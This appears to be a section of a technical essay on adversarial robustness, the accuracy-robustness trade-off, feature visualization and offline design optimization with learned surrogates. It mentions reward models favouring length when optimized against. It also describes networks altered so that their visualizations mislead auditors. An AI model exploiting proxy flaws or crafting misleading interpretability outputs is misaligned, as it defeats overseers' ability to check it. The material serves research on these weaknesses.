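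The ceiling near 90% seems to come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. If people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. After adding GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed their original category, because they were ambiguous or looked convincingly like something else. So even at 8/255, the assumption that no permitted change alters the true label fails for about 7% of test images when the attack targets a highly robust network. Leaving those images out raises the network's score to 79.49%. The study was small and all its participants were members of the research team, but its ceiling agrees with the one the formula predicts.

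Progress since then has been slow, as they forecast. The best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's 2026 compilation, 75.28%, is less than two percentage points higher than theirs.

### When the test score stops improving

People normally stop adding training data to a learned proxy when its test score levels off. In the Gaussian example, the test score is nearly perfect after four training examples. A test set of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no mistakes with either four or fourteen training examples, but accuracy under attack is 43% with four and 99% with fourteen.

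Choosing between networks by their accuracy on clean test images can even mean picking the less robust one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. With perturbations limited to 12/255, the standard one-step method gave 80.23% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. A modified version gave 71.12% on clean images and 32.13% under attack.

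The same calculation also applies when the weighted sum is an objective to maximize. Let U be the sum with the true entries of θ and V the sum with the learned weights, and let an optimizer move every number in an input by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises V. With one training example, V separates the classes with 99% accuracy, but 42% of its weights have the wrong sign. The optimizer therefore raises U by only about a sixth of the maximum possible, and V rises 24 times as much as U. With 14 examples, when the classifier is 99% accurate under attack, 22% of the weights still have the wrong sign.

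A reward model's test score is its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. If that accuracy stops improving as engineers collect more pairs, more data of the same kind won't make the model much better at judging ordinary answers. But to find out whether they have enough data for optimization, they have to optimize against the model and ask people to judge the resulting answers.

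## Whether robustness costs accuracy

In the task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some tasks no such classifier exists, so robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs however much data is available. Adversarially trained networks nearly always lose some accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or comes from current training methods.

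### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues start with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. An input contains one reliable number, x₁, and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Each weak number is mostly noise, with an average that leans slightly towards the label. Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 3,072 and η is 0.05. The weak numbers are then the same as in the earlier example of a fragile sum. The sign of a single one matches the label only 52% of the time, but the sign of their sum matches it 99.7% of the time. The reliable number matches the label 95% of the time, so the weak numbers together are much more useful to a classifier judged on ordinary inputs.

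An attacker who can change every number by 0.1, or 2η, can move the average of each weak number from 0.05y to −0.05y. The weak numbers then have the same distribution as those of an input with the opposite label, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses their total drops to 0.3%. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The most accurate classifier possible combines all the numbers and is right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs but only about 1% of attacked ones.

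The theorem covers every classifier, whatever its form. Write δ for its error rate on ordinary inputs. If the attacker can change each number by at least 2η, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19:

| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
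| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof uses pairs of inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Suppose x₁ is +1 and the weak numbers lean towards −1. This can happen without an attack if the label is −1 and x₁ is wrong, or under attack if the label is +1, x₁ is right and the attacker has shifted the weak numbers. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so if it answers +1, it is right under attack and wrong on the ordinary input. Since x₁ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, each point of error on such ordinary inputs allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. When x₁ and the weak numbers agree, each point of error allows at most 1/19 of a point of accuracy under attack, so those inputs can't raise the limit.

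Unlimited data doesn't remove the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because it holds even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. More examples bring an ordinary learner closer to the classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy, which fails under almost every attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on worst-case inputs gives the weak features no weight and is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

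They found a similar pattern in real images. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% accuracy on clean images and at most 1% under attack. Adversarial training with perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced clean accuracy to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%, and raised accuracy under attack to 69.9%, 57.8% and 41.9%. The toy task would lead us to expect such losses, but so would explanations in which robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict.

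### Evidence that both are possible

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while attackers are usually allowed to change each value by at most 8. After the researchers excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the usual attack limit in all four datasets.

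Yang and colleagues prove that if every two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any change smaller than r. It gives an image the label of the class with the nearest member. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class, so after a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy isn't intrinsic to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in their toy task overlap, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

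This reply is weaker than it looks, because a sample from the toy task would also appear separated, even though no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. Independent noise in 3,072 numbers keeps any two draws far apart. Among 60,000 draws, the two closest examples with opposite labels would typically differ by about 3.8 in the number where they differ most, which is 38 times the attacker's limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. The classifier in their proof also needs to know the distance from an image to every possible cat, which is a large part of what a learner is trying to find out.

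Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue more simply, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, that people are classifiers that are both accurate and robust, because changes they can't notice don't affect their answers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people do worse than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. The small study by Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier put human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%, whereas the best ordinary network gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. Human performance therefore shows that a classifier can be fairly accurate and robust, but not that it can keep 99.5% accuracy under attack.

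### How correct examples can make a model worse

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. In their analysis, a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, but training on additional, correctly labelled examples can still raise the error on ordinary inputs.

Their simplest case is a model that multiplies each of three numbers by a weight and adds the results. Many sets of weights fit a few examples equally well, so the learner chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the correct score is just the first number, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0), and the three numbers are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1, 9 and 1.

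1. The learner sees the input (0, 0, 1), whose score is 0. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 0), and the average squared error on new inputs is 1.
2. The learner also sees (1, 1, 0), whose score is 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0). The error from the first number falls from 1 to 0.25, but the second number now adds an error of 9 × 0.25, so the total rises to 2.5.
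3. The learner also sees (1, 0, 0), whose score is 1. The only weights that fit are (1, 0, 0), and the error is 0.

The example in step 2 was correct, but it made the learner put weight on the second number, where a mistake does more damage. Adversarial training can have the same effect when it adds altered copies of a limited number of images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for fitting a curve to a staircase, where the loss in accuracy from robust training shrinks as the number of examples grows.

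Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy also shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the number of labelled images increases. Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were more. Raghunathan and colleagues describe work by Min and colleagues (2020) that could reconcile the two results. When the permitted changes to the inputs are small, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. When the changes are large enough to alter the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues tested this only on simulated data.

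If a shortage of data causes the loss, unlabelled images should reduce it. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels extra images, and engineers then use adversarial training on the whole collection. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the loss completely for linear models with noise-free scores and unlimited unlabelled inputs. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and attacks of up to 8/255:

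| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. Robustness to other changes may not reduce clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised accuracy against the worst such change from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

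### Other faults in current training

Yang and colleagues also traced much of the loss to poor generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, while an ordinary network got 93.8% of the test images right. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved accuracy under attack for only one of the three robust methods they tested, and the most robust network still had about 9 points less clean accuracy than an ordinary one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust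 classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some training images are so close to the network's decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 is enough to flip the prediction. When they applied the full 8/255 change only to the other images and a much smaller one to these, the network was about as robust as before and its clean accuracy improved. Adversarial training had apparently been reducing accuracy on those images for little gain in robustness. They built a training method on this finding and report higher clean accuracy and robustness than the four standard methods they compared it with.

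*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) suggests that robust classifiers exist but are more complex than the ones engineers train. Nakkiran constructs tasks in which every simple classifier fails under attack but a more complex one, sometimes exponentially more complex, is robust. The rounding example in the last section is a mild version, since every linear classifier failed but rounding the inputs first solved the problem. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because standard networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled data. But a network that can memorize its training set may still need to be larger to be robust on new images, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that network size and the amount of training data had to grow together.

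### How the cost depends on the size of the changes

Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree because they address different questions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind chatbots that learns each new classification task from examples in its input. One result is that adversarial training across many tasks can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

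The reason is visible in the formula for the best classifier. Suppose that the two classes have averages μ and −μ and share the same Gaussian noise, with covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs weights the numbers by Σ⁻¹μ, and the most robust one weights them by

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the attacker's limit. Adding τ makes every number look noisier than it is, which matters most for numbers that are precise but differ little between the classes. For example, let the first number average ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second average ±0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second number predicts the label better, but it's easier to reverse. The formula gives these results for an attacker with an L2 limit:

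| Attacker's limit | Most accurate classifier, clean | Most accurate classifier, attacked | Most robust classifier, clean | Most robust classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 32.6% | 87.8% | 78.0% |

In this task, robustness lowers clean accuracy by 11 points when changes are limited to 0.3 and by about 0.02 points when they are limited to 0.03, so the loss is negligible for small enough changes.

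Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a general result about small changes. They compare the region that the most accurate classifier assigns to a class with the region that the most robust classifier assigns to it, allowing regions of any shape. Within any bounded part of the input space, no point of either region is farther from the other region than

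$$C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\quad\text{in general, or}\quad C_1\,\varepsilon\quad\text{if the boundary is smooth}$$

where ε is the attacker's limit and the constants don't depend on it. An earlier bound grew as ε to the power 1/(d + 2), which for CIFAR-10 images is almost exactly 1 at any realistic limit. The new exponents don't depend on d, although the constants do. The proof assumes that the probability densities of the classes are continuous and that the more likely class becomes clearly more likely as one moves away from the boundary.

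The theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. Their own result is about the distance between regions, which they call geometric accuracy, and that distance can be small while many answers change. In the toy task, the total of the weak numbers defines a boundary, and a typical input is only 0.05 per number from it. Moving the boundary by 0.1 therefore changes the answer on almost every input of one class. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it needs on the order of ε to the power −Cd examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 8/255, the smallest such number has about 6,900 digits. The theorem therefore shows that the conflict disappears as the limit goes to zero, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy is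 lost at the limits engineers use.

### What robust networks lose in practice

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model and then against an ordinary model of the same or similar design. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger photographs.

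| Images and attacker's limit | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a matched design | Loss against an exact match only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may also be larger or better designed. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel found a published accuracy for the exact design in only 90 of the 184 matched cases and used a related design for the other 94. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the larger network would do better than that with ordinary training,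 the comparison understates the loss. This may be why the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the L2 limit, with 95.51% clean accuracy, appears slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

One of the CIFAR-100 figures looks like a mistake. Bunzel reports that the most robust model on that dataset has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8. Matched ordinary models have a median accuracy of 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and compared with that the loss would be under 6 points. If other stand-ins have the same error, the average loss of 17.5 points is too high, and the 14.0 from exact matches is safer, though it is based on only ten models.

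The losses in accuracy are therefore real, but they aren't entirely unavoidable. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 93.6% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection, while accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 75.28%. The earlier network was therefore far from a limit where one could improve only at the expense of the other. At 8/255 some of the loss is probably unavoidable, since changes of that size can make some pictures ambiguous even to people. Better training and more data have removed a good deal of the rest.

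### Choosing a proxy by its test accuracy

Suppose engineers on the toy task must choose between a proxy that uses the total of the weak numbers, which is 99.7% accurate on ordinary inputs, and one that uses only the reliable number, which is 95% accurate. The first, fragile proxy would score higher on a test of 200 ordinary inputs more than 99.9% of the time, and on a larger test it would do so even more often. If the engineers accept only proxies that are at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, then by the theorem any proxy they choose will be at most 19% accurate under attack.

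The fragile proxy is a sensible choice if attackers alter fewer than about 5% of the inputs, because it then makes fewer mistakes overall. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that self-driving cars mostly encounter regular street signs, so a designer might forgo robustness if it reduced ordinary accuracy. But when an optimizer uses the proxy as its objective, it selects nearly all the inputs by their scores.

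Choosing models by test accuracy can favor less robust ones even if robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict. No robust model in Bunzel's collection matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on the same images, so a team choosing by test accuracy alone would never pick a robust one. Something similar can happen with reward models. Singhal and colleagues' reward model lost accuracy when they rebalanced its training data for length, so engineers comparing the two versions on held-out pairs would have kept the original, which rewards length.

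## Images and designs made by maximizing a network's output

The search for adversarial examples usually starts from a photograph and stays close to it. Researchers and engineers also maximize a network's output over all possible inputs, either to see what an image classifier responds to or to find better proteins, materials or wings. In both cases, the error that matters is the proxy's error on the input that maximizes its output, which a test on ordinary inputs doesn't measure.

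### Activation maximization

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, constructs an image that strongly activates one unit of an artificial neural network. A unit is a single number that the network computes, such as its score for one category. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many pictures while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to a bar of light at certain angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) survey the equivalent method for artificial networks in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

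The method works like projected gradient ascent, but it starts from random noise and has no limit on distance from a natural image. Each step moves the image a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation a(x) fastest, until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed. With η for the step size, one step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

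In the survey's example, the unit is the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The search produces high-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. CaffeNet labels the noise "bell pepper", but a person does not see a bell pepper in it.

The result also depends on whether researchers maximize a category's raw score or its probability. An image that raises the raw score for "hartebeest" may raise the score for "impala" even more, because the two antelopes look alike. To avoid this, researchers can maximize the probability of "hartebeest", which rises only if the hartebeest score rises relative to the others.

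### High confidence in unrecognizable images

The search doesn't need gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes stored images and keeps a new image if the network gives it a higher probability for some category than any earlier image. They ran it against a digit classifier with a test error of 0.94% and an ImageNet classifier with an error of 42.6%. In one version, each pixel could change independently. In the other, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns.

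| Classifier | How the image varies | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images looked nothing like handwritten digits, and people would not have guessed the ImageNet categories without a hint. Even the least successful combination reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 categories. Gradient ascent on the ImageNet classifier produced a third kind of mostly unrecognizable image, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

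The images still had some features of the classes they were labeled as. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one such element many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Of the images evolved against one ImageNet network, on average 64.4% got the same label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. Most of the patterns therefore weren't specific to a single network, although only 6.1% of the images got more than 99% confidence from both.

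The formulas could have drawn recognizable objects. On Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing the ones they like, the same kind of formula has produced pictures that people can name, and the ImageNet classifier's top label was often related to the name. The two sets of images differ because people selected one, while the other was selected for high classifier scores. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a classifier learns the boundaries between categories. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs, and an image deep inside this region can get a very high probability without resembling any of those photographs.

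They also tried adding the unrecognizable images to the training data as an extra category. For digits this didn't help, even after 15 rounds, when the extra category made up a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet, one round with 9,000 such images cut the median confidence that evolution reached from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the extra category. It had learned to detect images drawn by formulas, so the improvement may not carry over to a search that generates images another way.

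### Constraints that make the images legible

Noise is of little use to someone who wants to know what a unit detects, so researchers subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for images unlike photographs:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big(a(x)-R(x)\big)$$

R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. A program can also apply a constraint directly, for example by blurring the image slightly at every step. Another method shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little. With constraints like these, the search for "bell pepper" produces images with several pieces of pepper scattered about.

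A learned image prior constrains the search more strongly. Researchers train a second network, the generator, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, then search over those numbers instead of the pixels. The search can return only images the generator can produce. These have natural colours and show whole objects, so they look much more like photographs.

This improvement makes the images harder to interpret, as the probabilities in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues show. A search that favours both a category y and realistic images climbs the sum

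$$\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

where the classifier supplies the first term and the constraint supplies the second. The survey shows what different constraints produce for the same CaffeNet units, and the pictures vary a great deal. The network was the same each time, so the variation must come from the methods. Suppose a unit responds only to shiny green skin. A generator trained on photographs will tend to draw that skin on a whole pepper, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the unit recognizes the vegetable's shape. The survey leaves open whether such networks learn whole objects or only their distinctive parts.

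One can test what the network itself contributes by changing how it is trained and using no image prior. Some evidence comes from the attack on Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network, since that attack used neither blurring nor a generator. More than a quarter of the images that fooled the network no longer clearly showed their original category to people. Ordinary networks change their answers after changes that mean nothing to a person, so adversarial training seems to make the score depend more on patterns that people also use. But every search started from a photograph and could change each pixel by at most 8/255, so most of the realism came from the photograph, and the result is weak evidence about what a search from noise would produce.

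### Whether the images explain the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give three reasons to doubt feature visualizations. First, they built networks whose visualizations are misleading by design. In one, they added a detector to a standard ImageNet classifier that distinguished photographs from the images that arise during activation maximization with 99.49% accuracy. One altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but it responded to doughnuts when the detector classified the input as a visualization, so maximizing its activation produced an image of a doughnut. They could make the visualizations of last-layer units show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every visualization in that layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

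Another alteration needed no detector. Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive below the highest activation they had seen on natural images. Visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another classifier then looked almost the same, and its accuracy didn't change. Both alterations require access to the network, so they are mainly a concern for outside auditors who rely on such images. They also show that a network's behaviour on photographs puts almost no limit on the images that maximize its activations.

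To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations layer by layer in an unaltered classifier. They set the similarity between two photographs of the same category to 1 and the similarity between photographs of different categories to 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between a visualization of a category and photographs of that category was about 0, and it rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have different edges and textures from a photograph. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that activations should still match in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and in many of those layers they didn't. They tested one visualization method on the final category scores, so other methods or units might do better.

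Their theorem concerns what anyone could infer from a perfect visualization. Suppose that a function f gives every input a value between its minimum and its maximum, and an observer knows exactly which inputs give these two values, and what the values are. For every rule the observer might use to predict f elsewhere, some function with the same minimum and maximum makes the rule wrong at some input by at least

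$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Guessing the midpoint everywhere is never worse than that. A one-variable example shows why. Two functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 can both be lowest at 0, with value 0, and highest at 1, with value 1. One stays at 0 until just before the end and then rises sharply. The other rises sharply at the start and stays close to 1. Their visualizations are the same, but at ½ the first function is 0 and the second is almost 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by about ½ or more for at least one of them. The theorem still holds if the observer knows that f is a neural network.

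An image that maximizes a network's output is a poor guide to the network's average behaviour, just as test error, which is an average, is a poor guide to the maximum. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such a visualization is informative, but it may still be, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to form hypotheses and checking them with other methods.

### Designing by maximizing a surrogate

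In offline model-based optimization, engineers have a fixed set of designs with measured values, such as protein sequences and their brightness, and can't test new designs during the search. They train a network, called the surrogate, to predict a design's value, then use gradient ascent to find a design with a high predicted value. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that valid designs often occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space. A search that moves far from its starting design will therefore almost always leave that region and move towards designs whose value the surrogate overestimates. The density of the search's designs relative to the training data can be unlimited there, so a low test error doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate on the designs the search finds.

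Suppose a design is a single number x with a true value of 6x − x², and engineers have measured the designs 0, 1 and 2, whose values are 0, 5 and 8. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 4 and misses the measurements by at most 0.67. A search that starts at the best measured design, x = 2, and takes one step equal to the slope ends at x = 6, where the line predicts a value of 24.3 but the true value is 0.

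Trabucco and colleagues' remedy is to run the search during training and penalize the scores it finds. They call the result a conservative objective model. If μ is the distribution of designs that gradient ascent reaches from the measured ones, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(V(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[V(x)]\Big)$$

The first part is the ordinary squared error on the measured values y. The second lowers the scores of designs that the search finds and raises those of measured designs, which prevents the surrogate from underestimating everything. In the example, if each training update treats the designs found as fixed, the slope becomes 8/(2 + 3α):

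| Weight α | Design found | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24.3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 10.3 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

If the penalty weight α is too small, the surrogate still overestimates the design's score. A very large weight keeps the search close to the data. An intermediate weight gives the best design, although the surrogate's prediction for it is off by 2.7. Trabucco and colleagues cap how far the average predicted score of designs found by the search may exceed that of the data, and adjust α during training to respect the cap. They also use 50 steps of gradient ascent in both training and the final search, so that the final search doesn't go much further than the designs penalized in training.

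They prove, under assumptions about smoothness and how the network trains, that with a large enough α the average score of the designs found is no higher than their average true value. Because this result covers only the average, one design could still be badly overestimated if many others are underestimated.

### Predicted and true values

Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of benchmarks for offline optimization. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the highest true score among them, averaged over eight runs. The method in the last column maximizes the lowest prediction from several surrogates.

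| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Lowest of several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robot, 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 |
| Four-legged robot, 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Robot controller, 5,126 numbers | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 |
| Superconductor, 86 numbers | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
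| Untranslated DNA, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 |

For the ant-like robot, even the best of 128 designs scored about half as well as a design the engineers already had. Plain ascent beat the data on most of the other tasks, so maximizing a learned score often works. But for the superconductor, the protein and the untranslated DNA, the "true" score also comes from a learned model, which may share some of the surrogate's errors. Of the four tasks with exact scores, plain ascent clearly beat the data only on DNA binding.

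Conservative models beat the best measured design on all seven tasks, and no other method in the comparison did. On the robot controller, they scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method. The penalty sometimes lowered scores on tasks where plain ascent already worked. On the superconductor, the conservative models scored only 0.439, losing most of plain ascent's gain over the data, and on DNA binding they scored 0.945, slightly below plain ascent. On the protein and the untranslated DNA, the penalty made almost no difference. Trabucco and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues (2019) as evidence that robust models also overestimate less. They doubt that robustness is enough for design problems, because robust training encourages a smooth surrogate and the true objective may not be smooth.

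A study of glider wings compares predictions with true values more directly. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, trained a group of five networks on 150,000 runs of an aerodynamic simulator. They compared 16,384 wing shapes, rejected any that were too far from the training designs, and ranked the rest by a pessimistic estimate of drag, load and stability. They then fixed 20 wings and simulated each at three speeds:

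| Designs | Average normalized error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test designs | 0.0223 |
| Test designs deliberately unlike the training data | 0.0595 |
| The 20 optimized wings | 0.0228 |

Optimization barely increased the error here. The search was mild because it chose among sampled shapes instead of climbing a gradient, and the data were dense. With eight input numbers, 150,000 simulations are as dense as a grid with about 4.4 values for each number, while the 25,009 designs for the ant-like robot, with 60 numbers each, are as dense as a grid with 1.2. The error on designs unlike the data was 2.7 times the ordinary error, which suggests that the limit on distance from the data prevented larger errors. The predictions and the "true" values also come from the same simulator, so the table doesn't show the simulator's own errors in representing real wings.

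### Training goals for later optimization

Some functions are easy to predict on average but impossible to optimize from examples. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such results. One concerns choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible, such as sites for phone masts that reach the most homes. With exact values, a greedy method that keeps adding the best next site achieves at least 63% of the maximum. A learner can also predict the coverage of most choices very well from a reasonable number of examples. But with only those examples, no method can guarantee more than a share of the maximum that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the problem's size. Another result concerns convex, or bowl-shaped, functions with values from 0 to 1, where no method can guarantee to get closer than about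 ½ to the minimum. In both cases, the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the examples contain too little information about it.

Qian and colleagues then prove that, for several kinds of problem, it is enough for a surrogate to be accurate at the points the optimizer visits. If the greedy method chooses 10 sites and the surrogate is within 1% of the true value at every choice the method evaluates, their formula guarantees 59% of the maximum, compared with 65% for exact values. With errors of up to 10%, the guarantee falls to 30%. For gradient descent on convex functions, the surrogate's slopes must be accurate at each point the search visits. These conditions are much weaker than accuracy everywhere, but engineers can't check them on held-out data, because the optimizer's path depends on the surrogate's errors.

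Other work in 2026 changes what the surrogate learns. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which design is best, so squared error penalizes mistakes that don't matter. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that instead trains the surrogate to match the slopes of the true function. Nobody has measured those slopes, so the method takes pairs of designs and adds up the surrogate's slope along the line between them. That sum equals the difference between the surrogate's scores for the two designs, so training fits differences in value and ignores the overall level. The method needs a lot of data, so Fadhel and colleagues first train the surrogate on artificial functions that resemble the real one.

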